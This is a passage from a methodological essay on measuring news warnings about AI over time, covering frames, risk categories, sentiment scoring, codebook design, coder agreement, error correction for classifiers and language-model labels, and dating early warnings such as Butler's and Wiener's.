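| Public accountability | ++ | something people are responsible for shaping well |
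| Social progress and economic development | ++ | a source of growth and better living standards |
| (Scientific) uncertainty | +- | a black box that nobody fully understands |
| Ethics | +- | a question of right and wrong |
| Conflict | -- | unreliable or unwelcome, but in use anyway |
| Kasparov syndrome | -- | a rival that may come to overrule people |
| Shortcoming | -- | a machine that falls short and needs supervision |
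| Frankenstein monster | --- | a threat to humankind, with control already lost |

"Helping hand", "Shortcoming" and "Conflict" were the most common frames overall. More than half of the articles on sport used "Helping hand", while "Conflict" and "Frankenstein monster" were the most common in articles on politics. Cools and colleagues conclude that coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic overall, though it leaned dystopian from 1985 to the end of the 1990s and became more utopian after that.

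Not every article in the "dystopian" group warns of danger. The group includes "Shortcoming", and one of its examples is a 1989 Washington Post article about translation programs whose output was "often incomprehensible". Counting the whole group as warnings would suggest that warnings were more common before 2000. The late 1980s and early 1990s were also an "AI winter", when interest in the field and funding for it fell sharply, so some of the early gloom was probably disappointment.

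Some of the clearest warnings fall outside the dystopian group. Cools and colleagues rate "Ethics" as neutral, yet it is a common frame for articles about autonomous weapons, and their description of it includes technology taking control away from people. "Frankenstein monster", the most extreme frame, is also milder than its name. The example in its definition is an algorithm or machine that takes over jobs, and the frame is especially prominent in articles about work. Job loss is also the example for "Kasparov syndrome". The number of "Frankenstein monster" articles therefore doesn't measure how many articles warn about extinction.

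The claim that coverage was optimistic overall also depends on which frames are compared. Cools and colleagues write that "Gate to heaven" and "Helping hand" were more prominent than "Frankenstein monster" and "Shortcoming". This comparison leaves out "Conflict", one of the three most common frames.

### The risk categories of 2025

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted AI warnings by type, using English-language news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise each negative effect in one sentence. This gave 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest, giving each summary a single category.

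The researchers started from an existing list of risks drawn from eight government and 16 company policies, and added a category whenever a summary didn't fit. One of the 16 categories they added was existential risk, which they defined as the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation due to AI.

They reported results only for the six broad categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of what the human readers had found. Among articles that mentioned at least one negative effect, 50.6% mentioned societal risks, which include job losses, election misinformation and unstable markets. Legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and bias appeared in 32.9%, cognitive risks such as over-reliance in 14.2%, content safety risks in 8.3%, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. Existential risks appeared in only about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles in the sample.

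The borders between the categories are partly arbitrary. A warning that people might lose control of the financial system counts as societal, while one about losing control of AI in a way that leads to war counts as existential. The existential category is also harder to reproduce because the printed instructions to GPT-4o give it the wrong definition, one about unequal access to AI that was evidently copied from the entry on ethics. GPT-4o still found about 36 of the 38 existential warnings in the hand-sorted sample, so either the mistake is only in the printed version or the model relied on the category's name.

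A second study by the same three researchers shows, probably unintentionally, how much the choice of categories matters. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) took articles from the same news database and the same months, but from only six countries. It used the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks and has no separate domain for existential risk. Warnings that AI might wipe out humankind went into "AI system safety, failures & limitations", together with complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails break easily. This domain appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, whereas existential risk had appeared in 6.7% of the North American articles in the first study.

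Someone writing about press coverage of "AI safety" could therefore report that it makes up one article in five or one in fifteen, depending on the study. The two samples differ, since the first includes Canada, but most of the gap presumably comes from how broadly each study defined the category. Other domains were broad too. Some right-leaning American outlets complained that the government might use AI to push a leftist agenda, and Allaham and colleagues counted this as a risk of malicious use. Both studies begin in January 2022, so neither can show whether such warnings were rarer in earlier decades.

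### Why negative tone is not danger

Sentiment analysis scores a text from negative to positive. The simplest programs count words from a list: "killed" lowers the score and "progress" raises it. Newer ones use a model trained on examples. Researchers like the method because it can process a whole archive with little effort. But it measures a text's tone, which can differ from its claims about danger.

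An article can use negative words about AI without warning of danger. In 1988, for example, a New York Times article about machines that could do too little said the AI industry was going through a "retrenchment" after "setbacks". A forecast that computers will soon be brilliant and surpass us at everything would frighten many people, even though most of its words are positive. Fast and Horvitz note that traditional sentiment analysis doesn't capture the difference between positive words and an optimistic view of AI, so they had people rate each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic. Even their scale doesn't isolate danger, since a person can be pessimistic about AI because it keeps failing.

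Headlines cause the same problem. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) lists the headline "Meet ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job" as both positive and negative. The study's overall totals also hid the worry about work. It found 3,427 positive headlines and 1,503 negative ones over four months, but among headlines containing the word "job", negative ones outnumbered both positive and neutral ones.

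Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many computer scientists privately describe the coverage as relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". The best-known study of tone, *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Maskal, 2020), examined the related belief that negative coverage, especially with pictures from *The Terminator*, is to blame for public concern about AI. Garvey and Maskal call this climate of risk perception "Terminator Syndrome". Their sentiment analysis of AI coverage from 1956 to 2018 by the New York Times and several other news organisations found no support for the claim that the press is biased against AI. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarises their result as mostly positive coverage over six decades, and lists agencies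 such as Reuters and the Associated Press among their sources.

This is useful evidence against the complaint, but it can't show whether the number of warnings grew. Suppose a newspaper prints 20 articles about AI in one year, two of them warnings, and 200 in a later year, 14 of them warnings. If each warning scores −1 and every other article +0.5, the average tone improves from 0.35 to about 0.40, even though the number of warnings has risen sevenfold.

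The early decades probably also contribute little to the result. Fast and Horvitz searched the abstracts of New York Times articles from 1956 to 1986 and found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first from 1977. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* says that studies such as Garvey and Maskal's often rely on black-box methods, which makes it hard to tell what their scores measure.

A study that found articles about AI had become more negative would still need to compare them with news in general. Rozado's *The Increasing Negativity and Emotionality of News Media Headlines* analysed 23 million headlines on all subjects from 47 outlets popular in the United States and found that they became more negative between 2000 and 2019. Headlines about AI could have followed that trend without any new fear of AI. Outside events can also affect the tone of coverage. *Partisan Media Sentiment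 Toward Artificial Intelligence* found that coverage became more negative after the death of George Floyd in 2020, which heightened sensitivity about social bias. This change may reflect a real concern about biased software, but it has little to do with fear of losing control of AI.

The tone of coverage also depends on which sources a news database includes. Xian and colleagues found that coverage of generative AI was neutral to positive overall, with business articles more positive than those on regulation and security. About one in eight of their 24,827 articles came from PR Newswire or Business Wire, which distribute company announcements. Companies write these to sound positive, so including them probably raised the average tone.

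Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) searched nearly 70,000 AI-related headlines for alarmist and fear-inducing language, which is a closer match to danger. This rule suits their question of how the wording of news affects public perceptions. As a count of warnings, though, it would include an alarmist headline about a harmless chatbot and miss a sober one about computers and nuclear weapons. The researchers also start from the view that public fear of AI is often out of proportion to what AI can do, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

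### Six articles under five rules

The table applies five of the rules to six articles, regardless of the years each study covered and on the assumption that each article contained the study's search terms. Fast and Horvitz mention the first three subjects in their account of New York Times coverage. Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The last article is based on a 2016 headline in the Independent about American criminal justice software that was "biased against black inmates". The final column uses the six categories reported in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*.

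| Article | Concern in a paragraph | Critical headline | Risk dictionary | Dystopian frame | Six risk categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory worker killed by a robot arm, early 1980s | Doubtful: no concern covers accidents | Yes | No | Yes: "Shortcoming" or "Frankenstein monster" | No: safety is not among the six |
| Computers controlling missile defence, 1986 | Only if the paragraph suggests harm | Only if the headline is negative | No | Probably not: "Ethics", rated neutral | No: unsafe military use is not among the six |
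| Deep Blue's win, 1997 | No | Perhaps, if it dwells on the human's defeat | No | Yes: "Kasparov syndrome" | Probably not |
| Review of a film about rogue machines | Yes: loss of control | Rarely | No | Probably: "Frankenstein monster" | Unclear: the instructions don't mention fiction |
| Algorithm blamed for a market crash | No | Yes | No | Yes: "Shortcoming" | Yes: societal |
| Biased sentencing tool, 2016 | Doubtful: perhaps "absence of ethics" | Yes | Yes: data bias | Doubtful: "Ethics" or "Shortcoming" | Yes: legal and rights-related |

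No article clearly counts under every rule, and the one on missile defence doesn't clearly count under any. Fast and Horvitz's rule clearly includes only the film review. Although the robot arm killed a real person, the 2025 categories leave the death out because GPT-4o was too unreliable on the broad category that contained safety risks.

The choice of rule also changes the apparent date of the first warning. The earliest of these articles is from the early 1980s if we go by critical headlines, but from 2016 if we go by the risk dictionary. A researcher using only the dictionary could conclude in good faith that the press had begun to worry only recently.

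The differences would be larger without the assumption about search terms, because many reports of a market crash or a sentencing tool would not have mentioned AI.

### What a codebook has to state

The choice of which harms to count affects the result most. Researchers are more likely to find continuity if they include unemployment, because people have feared for their jobs in each wave of automation. Counting only extinction makes concern look newer, since such warnings were a much smaller part of the early coverage. A list of harms drawn from recent news has the same effect. Nguyen and Hekman wrote their dictionary after reading 180 articles, and a word such as "deepfake" could not appear in a newspaper from 1985. To be fair to both periods, a researcher would have to read both old and new articles before writing the list.

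Coders also need a rule on whether the harm must have already happened. Requiring this would exclude most warnings from before the 1980s, because few of the machines that people feared existed yet. Kayser-Bril argues that policymakers discussed only proven risks before 2023, and testing that claim requires counting past harms and predictions separately.

News reporters seldom issue warnings themselves. They quote people who do, and columnists sometimes mention a warning only to mock it. Counting every mention tends to overstate the number of new warnings, because a famous warning attracts replies, jokes and retrospectives that are then counted as further warnings. Fast and Horvitz found something similar with their seventh concern, slow progress, where many of the recent articles that expressed it were about earlier disappointments. Counting only warnings that the writer endorses would exclude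 most news reports, so it is better to record whether an article endorses, reports or rejects the warning.

Counting reviews of films and novels about dangerous machines makes concern about AI look more continuous, because such reviews appear in every decade. Fast and Horvitz found that the association between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s. Some reviews discuss whether the danger is real, so a sensible compromise is to count only reviews that make a claim about the actual world and to report the others separately.

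If one paragraph of warning is enough for an article to count, the share of articles that count can rise simply because articles get longer. Nguyen and Hekman found that the average article about AI grew from 1,003 words in 2010 to 1,394 in 2020, or from about 20 paragraphs to 28 if a paragraph has 50 words. If each paragraph had a 1% chance of containing a warning, independently of the others, the share of articles with at least one would rise from 18% to 25% (1 − 0.99²⁰ and 1 − 0.99²⁸), even if journalists were no more worried. Counting only headlines avoids this problem but misses early warnings made in passing in general articles about computers. Nguyen and Hekman used an intermediate rule to collect their articles, requiring AI to appear twice in the text or once in the title or summary.

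Finally, the codebook must specify whether an article has to use the term "artificial intelligence". Requiring the term makes concern look newer, as a fixed search query does, because earlier writers warned about electronic brains, robots and automation. Without that requirement, concern can look more continuous than it was. A factory robot of the early 1980s repeated fixed movements, and the death it caused resembles other industrial accidents more than an AI system escaping human control. One reasonable test is whether the article attributes judgement, learning or independent action to the machine, whatever the writer calls it.

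None of the six articles in the table would qualify under a codebook that counted only headlines warning of extinction from something called AI, while most would qualify under one that counted any harm from any computer, real or fictional. Researchers can avoid choosing between these definitions by labelling each feature separately. The robot-arm article would get the labels "death", "already happened", "reported", "fact", "main subject" and "robot". Anyone could then count the same set of articles under a strict definition, a loose one or their own. If warnings rise under all of them, the choice of definition can't explain the growth, but if they rise under only one, researchers can use the labels to see which kind of warning increased.

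## Labelling the articles and correcting for errors

People or software must apply the codebook to thousands of articles, and every labeller makes mistakes. As with search errors, these mistakes distort a trend most when their rate changes from year to year.

### Who does the labelling

Coders, often students, train by learning the codebook, labelling the same practice articles and comparing their answers. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, put eleven coders through three rounds of test coding and adjusted the codebook during the process. Human coding gives careful labels, but it is slow and expensive.

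Crowd workers cost less than student coders. Fast and Horvitz hired readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 15 cents per task, or $3,825 in total. The workers saw some examples but were not trained as student coders are.

A trained classifier, such as the one Crépel and Cardon used to find critical headlines, learns from hand-labelled examples which words go with which label. It can therefore miss criticism that uses words not found in its examples. *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods* found that critical articles about algorithms discussed bias, surveillance and censorship, while those about robots and AI discussed physical safety and our ability to control machines. A classifier trained mostly on critical articles about algorithms would probably miss many of those about robots and AI.

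Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can label articles without examples. The researcher puts the codebook and the article into a prompt, and the model returns a label. This is cheap enough that the researcher can label a whole archive several times.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest check is percentage agreement, the share of articles that two coders label the same way. Fast and Horvitz report 97% agreement on whether a paragraph was related to AI and 70% on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

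Percentage agreement overstates how reliable coders are when a label is rare. Two coders who each marked a random 5% of articles as danger articles, without reading them, would agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), because both would nearly always answer "no".

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how much the coders would disagree if their labels were shuffled at random among the articles. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies the usual thresholds, under which labels are reliable from 0.80, tentative from 0.67 and unreliable below that.

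Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each finds five danger articles, but only two are the same. They disagree on six articles and agree on the other 94%. If their labels were shuffled at random, they would disagree on about 9.5 articles, so alpha is 1 − 6/9.5, or 0.37. Alpha is the fairer measure here because the coders found eight danger articles between them but agreed on only two.

Zai and colleagues instead used Brennan and Prediger's kappa, which assumes that a guessing coder would pick every label equally often. For the two coders above, chance agreement would then be 50% and kappa would be (0.94 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.88. The same labels can therefore look excellent by one measure and poor by another, so the kappa of 0.70 that the eleven coders reached on frames is not comparable with an alpha of 0.70.

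An unclear codebook often causes low agreement between annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each labelled 100 texts per study from 14 published political science studies. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. For one of the harder concepts, mentions of an adversary's domestic politics, they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, still below the usual threshold.

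High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two coders can misread the codebook in the same way.

### One vote, two or three

Three workers labelled each paragraph, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of them had to tick a concern before it counted. They tested different thresholds on one concern, military uses of AI, by reading every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked for it and judging whether the paragraph expressed that concern.

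| Votes required | Precision | Recall (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Two of three | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The recall figures are only a proxy because nobody checked the paragraphs that all three workers had left blank. The one-vote rule scores 1.00 by definition, and true recall is probably lower under all three rules.

They required just one vote because many of the concerns were rare. Loss of control, for example, came up only 231 times in thirty years. If those are one-vote mentions and the military figures apply to them, about 187 were genuine. Requiring two votes would have kept about 110 of these, and requiring three about 34, roughly one a year, which is too few to show a trend.

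However, false positives distort the counts of rare concerns most. If each worker wrongly ticked "loss of control" in 0.3% of paragraphs, about 72 of the study's roughly 8,000 paragraphs would get the label by mistake, almost a third of its 231 mentions. The same 72 mistakes would matter little for a concern with 2,000 mentions. The test covered only military uses, so the precision for loss of control is unknown and could be well below 0.81.

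False positives at a steady rate make relative growth look smaller than it is. If the true share of articles rises from 1% to 4% and false positives add one percentage point to both figures, the measured share rises from 2% to 5%, so a fourfold increase looks like a 2.5-fold one.

### Manual and automated analysis of the same news

Zai and colleagues analysed AI coverage from eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers twice, by hand and by computer. The articles appeared between November 2020 and November 2022, just before ChatGPT launched. The coders dropped articles that only mentioned AI in passing, which left 1,588.

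For the automated analysis, a program sorted the text into 100 topics according to which words tended to occur together and whether they were positive, neutral or negative. Two of the researchers then used the 15 most typical words of each topic to assign it to one of the human coders' frames. A second program searched for names of people and organisations to identify who was speaking.

The two methods gave roughly similar results for subject matter. "Progress", which covers both everyday benefits and concrete harms such as misuse, was the most common frame in both, at 35.5% by hand and 29.6% by computer, and ethics was the least common of the main frames. But the results differed on whether the coverage was favourable. The human coders found mostly positive positions within the progress and economic frames, while the computer found mostly negative ones. Zai and colleagues explain that the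 program, like a dictionary search, ignores the context of words.

The results on speakers differed even more. In the hand coding, journalists supplied 62.6% of the frames and politicians 3.2%, whereas in the computer coding, journalists had 14.6% of the voices and politicians 32.8%. Journalists rarely name themselves in their own articles, and the program could not distinguish politicians who were speaking from those merely mentioned. The study reports that the difference in speakers was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), but this must be an error, because its chi-squared statistic of 56.2 with 7 degrees of freedom implies a p-value far below 0.001.

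This suggests that joining two studies into one long trend is risky. If hand-coded results for the 1990s showed mostly favourable coverage and automated results for the 2020s showed mostly unfavourable coverage, the change of method could account for the whole difference. Newer language models handle context much better than the program in this study, but a series that switches methods partway through still needs an overlap period measured both ways, as it does when search terms change.

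### Errors that change over time

A false trend can also arise when the method stays the same. A classifier trained on recent articles misses a larger share of older warnings, as a fixed search query does, so its recall is higher for later articles.

Correcting for this requires specificity as well as recall. Specificity is the share of articles that are not danger articles which the labeller correctly leaves out. With a specificity of 0.98, the labeller wrongly marks 2% of harmless articles. The observed share of danger articles is then a mixture of real finds and false alarms:

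observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for labels from language models.

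Suppose a classifier marks 10% of AI articles as danger articles in both 1990 and 2015. Its specificity is 0.98 in both years, but its recall is 0.50 in 1990 and 0.90 in 2015.

- 1990: (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.48, or about 16.7%
- 2015: (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9.1%

The chart would show a flat line even though the true share had fallen by almost half. The same classifier can also show growth where there was none. If the true share were 10% in both years, the classifier would report 6.8% for 1990 and 10.8% for 2015, and a researcher could easily write that warnings had risen by more than half.

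Labelling errors are less dangerous when their rates stay constant over time. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which is about drug discovery, shows that if recall and specificity are the same in two groups, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by recall + specificity − 1. With a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.98, a real rise of 10 percentage points would appear as a rise of 4.8 points, which is too small but in the right direction.

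The correction works badly for very rare warnings. If 0.5% of AI articles warn of extinction, a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 will flag about 2.4% of them, and more than four in five of those flags will be false positives. A researcher who underestimated the specificity as 0.97 would get a negative corrected share. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the observed share is below the assumed false-positive rate.

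A count of zero can also be uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of automated agents and reported no defects in one set of conversations. Without independent human labels, that result put no limit on the true number of defects. Likewise, if a classifier finds no warnings in newspapers from the 1960s and nobody has measured its recall for that decade, the newspapers may contain none or hundreds.

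### A hand-labelled sample for each decade

Recall and specificity have to come from hand-labelled articles, and a sample from one period is weak evidence about another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to compare comments in scientific peer reviews. It took its error rates from comparisons that involved at least one AI reviewer, and acknowledges that it had to assume the same rates held for comparisons between two humans. Such an assumption would be much harder to defend for newspapers published thirty years apart.

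A classifier trained on old articles can also mislabel recent ones. *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (2025) examined a news classifier with the topic label "blacks" and found that the label encoded racial attitudes of earlier decades, which could distort an analysis of today's news.

Researchers often report a single F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for their whole corpus. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) concludes that publishing such scores gives little protection against biased results. A classifier with an F1 score of 0.80 for 1986 to 2016 could perform well in the last decade but poorly in the first, especially since most AI articles are recent.

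Small hand-labelled samples leave the corrected share very uncertain. If the sample for 1990 contains 40 danger articles and the classifier found 20 of them, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 0.35 to 0.65. The true share in 1990 could then be anywhere from about 13% to 24%, even assuming there is no error in the specificity. At a true share of 16.7%, the researcher would have to read about 240 AI articles to find those 40.

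### Language models as annotators

The best current evidence suggests that language models label political texts about as well as careful people do. Nakamura and colleagues gave their 14 codebooks to 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.5 from April 2026. In the seven studies where the three human coders agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the human coders' average was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. The 165 crowd workers agreed with the human coders less than the models did.

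The models also had trouble with the same texts as the human coders. In the seven studies with higher agreement, the models matched the third coder about 89% of the time when the other two agreed on a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. Clearer instructions helped most recent models, but two small ones did worse with the longer codebook. The comparison somewhat favours the models because the human coders had no joint training and could not discuss difficult cases. A trained team would probably have agreed more often.

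Good labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models perform 37 labelling tasks from published research. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each result with the one from human labels. The best models led to the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads a researcher to a false conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it.

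Deliberately manipulating the results was easy. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. In 68.3% of cases where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. Someone who wanted to show that AI warnings began in 2023, or that they had never changed, could presumably keep trying prompts until one gave that result.

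The 31% includes every conclusion for which human and machine labels gave results on opposite sides of the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and mistakes were most common for results close to it. The best model, GPT-4o, is also far weaker than today's models. Still, some tasks had a high rate of wrong conclusions even though over 90% of their labels were accurate, because a few errors can matter a great deal if they fall mostly in one of the groups being compared, such as a single year in a trend in news coverage.

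Baumann and colleagues found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This seems to conflict with the finding that people and models struggle with the same texts, but they had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so their data could hardly show such a link.

General features of a prompt, such as its level of detail or whether it included examples, explained almost none of the differences in risk, but rewording a prompt could still flip an individual result. *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) notes that most tests of language models had reported results for only one prompt. A study of AI warnings should choose several models and prompts in advance and publish the trend from each.

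### Reading old articles with later knowledge

A language model that labels an article from 1964 was trained on text about ChatGPT, the open letters of 2023 and decades of argument about killer robots. It might mislabel a remark as a warning about AI when readers at the time took it for a joke about office machinery. Such errors would inflate the count of articles about AI dangers in the early decades and make concern look more continuous than it was.

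*Who Warmed the Archives?* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) measured a bias of this kind in models' ratings of old weather reports. Creanga and Dinu gave six models 702 mostly German passages from between 1500 and 2000 and asked how cold or warm the month had been, on a scale from −3 to +3. Relative to climate historians' ratings, all six models' ratings became warmer by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century as the passages became more recent. Creanga and Dinu suspected that the models were drawing on learned information that the world has warmed. They removed explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and retested four of the models, but the bias hardly changed.

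The effect was small, accounting for 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors. It may also have other causes, since older German is harder to read and the meaning of a phrase like "severe frost" may have shifted. But it shows that a model's errors can depend on the date of a text even when the date has been removed, and errors that vary with date distort a trend.

Asking the model to read like someone from the period probably won't solve the problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting modern models to write as people of the past did not give convincing results. It considers training a model solely on texts from the period the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism, but this is hard in practice. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes filtering library stamps, catalogue numbers and other modern additions out of scanned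 books, without being sure of removing them all. A model trained only on texts up to 1913 would also be little help with articles about computers, so labelling articles from the 1960s would require a model trained on texts up to that decade.

Human coders have hindsight too, and Creanga and Dinu suggest testing whether people show the same bias. If they do, hand-labelled samples will not reveal the bias, because the coders and the model will make the same mistakes. A codebook can reduce the problem by asking about what the article states, such as whether it says a machine could harm people, rather than whether it "anticipates" today's concerns.

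### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Researchers do not have to choose between a small set of human labels and a large set of machine labels. Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to correct the machine's total. In its simplest form, the formula is

true share ≈ human share in the sample + (machine share in all articles − machine share in the sample)

For example, a model might mark 10% of all AI articles from the 1990s as danger articles. The researcher labels a random 200 of the AI articles by hand and finds that 34 (17%) are danger articles. The model marked 22 of the same 200 (11%). The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more danger articles than the decade as a whole, so the estimate is 17% + (10% − 11%), or 16%. A refined version multiplies the difference in brackets by a weight that depends on how useful the model's labels are.

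Adding machine labels reduces the margin of error more when the machine is more accurate. With the recall and specificity assumed earlier for 2015, 200 hand-labelled articles alone would give a margin of about 4 percentage points, and adding the machine labels would cut it to 2.3. With the recall of 0.50 assumed for 1990, adding them would cut the margin only from 5.2 points to 4.3.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction, an older formula that uses the labeller's recall and specificity. Researchers can reuse those two figures on new material if the labeller's error rates stay the same. That assumption is in doubt for a trend over several decades. Taking a fresh random sample from each decade removes the need for that assumption.

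Design-based supervised learning applies a similar idea to each article, which makes it possible to fit a trend line or compare newspapers. An article that nobody has checked keeps the machine's score. If someone has checked it, its new score is

machine score + (human label − machine score) / probability of being checked

Suppose a researcher checks a random 10% of articles by hand, and a model has given one of them a score of 0.2, where 1 means a danger article. The researcher labels it a danger article, so its new score is 0.2 + 0.8/0.1, or 8.2. A score above 1 makes no sense for a single article, but this article also represents nine similar ones that nobody checked, and the average over many articles is accurate.

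The method works even if the machine labels are inaccurate, but every article must have a known chance, above zero, of being selected for hand-labelling. That chance can vary, so a researcher may check a larger proportion of articles from the 1960s, or of those that contain the word "danger". If the researcher hand-labelled only articles from 2015, those from 1990 would have no chance of selection and the correction would fail. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tested it on 18 tasks and notes that it does not cover changes in the type of text. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with only 25 human labels, the method's confidence intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time. That is impressive for so few labels, though the usual target is 95%.

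In tests by Baumann and colleagues, these corrections largely removed false discoveries but caused many more real effects to be missed, in some cases raising the share missed by 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any combination of the two. Relying on human labels alone is harder when the label is rare. If 5% of AI articles are danger articles, 1,000 human labels spread evenly over five decades would include about ten danger articles from each decade.

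The human labels may also be wrong. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose that two coders label a random sample of articles and that an expert then labels some of the same articles. The expert can focus on articles where the coders disagree but must also check some where they agree, since both coders may have made the same mistake. The method corrects the coders' labels using the expert's decisions, then uses the corrected labels to correct the machine's. In simulations, it reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided that the coders' labels were informative.

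Some articles have no clearly correct label, such as a column that might be mocking a warning or repeating it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the share of danger articles twice, first counting every ambiguous article as "no" and then as "yes". If 8% of AI articles in 1990 are clearly danger articles and another 6% are ambiguous, the share lies between 8% and 14%. If the figures for 2015 are 12% and 5%, the range is 12% to 17%. Because these ranges overlap, the labels alone would not show that the share had risen.

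## Dating the first warnings

A warning about AI can have four dates: when it was written, when it was published, when a general newspaper first reported it, and when newspapers began to cover warnings of that kind regularly. These dates can be far apart, and people who disagree about when fear of AI began are often comparing different dates.

*In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) describes a warning that Norbert Wiener wrote 64 years before the New York Times printed excerpts from it. In 1949, the Times asked him to describe the coming age of machines. He wrote a draft, then a second one at the editor's request. When the paper asked for the first draft again, he gave up, because he was in Mexico and the draft was in his office at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An independent scholar found the second draft in MIT's archives in December 2012, and the Times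 published the excerpts in May 2013.

A newspaper can also report a warning before the book containing it is published. The Brooklyn Daily Eagle reported the warnings in Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* on 18 August 1950, three days before the book went on sale.

Regular coverage is the hardest of the four to date, because "regular" has to be defined first. One workable rule is to date it from the first of five consecutive years in which a newspaper printed at least ten articles a year about AI dangers. A lower threshold can give an earlier date, so researchers should choose the threshold before looking at the counts.

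Which date matters depends on the claim being tested. An unpublished essay from 1949 is enough to refute the idea that the heads of today's AI companies invented the fear of AI. It doesn't affect Nirit Weiss-Blatt's account of 2023, which is about when a mass audience started to hear the warnings constantly.

### What a first hit shows

A first hit is the earliest article that a given search finds in a given archive. An idea must be at least as old as its first hit, but it could be much older.

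Histories of AI warnings often start with Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which a New Zealand newspaper printed in 1863. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, found a hint of the same unease in Benjamin Disraeli's 1844 novel *Coningsby*, whose narrator watches machines making machines and calls it a matter for "awful" speculation. Butler himself wrote that he had often heard people debate what kind of creature would succeed man. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, so older examples may exist in other languages.

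Finding more documents can only move the date of the first known warning earlier, unless the document that set the date was a mistake. A database may give an article the wrong year, or a search may match a word that meant something else at the time, so it is worth checking the printed page before calling an article the first warning.

Authors' memories can't replace archival records for dating early warnings. Butler wrote a second newspaper article on machines soon after the first but kept no copy and forgot the date. In *Butler and Mesopotamia*, a letter to the same newspaper, Primrose (1960) asked whether anyone had searched its files for the second article. In a note below the letter, the editor pointed to an item in the issue of 15 September 1863.

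### The chance of finding nothing

How soon a first hit appears depends heavily on the size of the archive. Let *N* be the number of searchable articles in a year, and *q* the chance that any one of them contains the phrase and that the search finds it. The chance that a single article is not a hit is 1 − *q*. If articles are independent of each other, the chance that none of the year's articles is a hit is (1 − *q*) to the power of *N*, which is very close to exp(−*Nq*) when *q* is small. Over several years, this becomes

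chance of no hit = exp(−Σ *N* × *q*)

where Σ means that the researcher works out *N* × *q* for each year and adds up the results.

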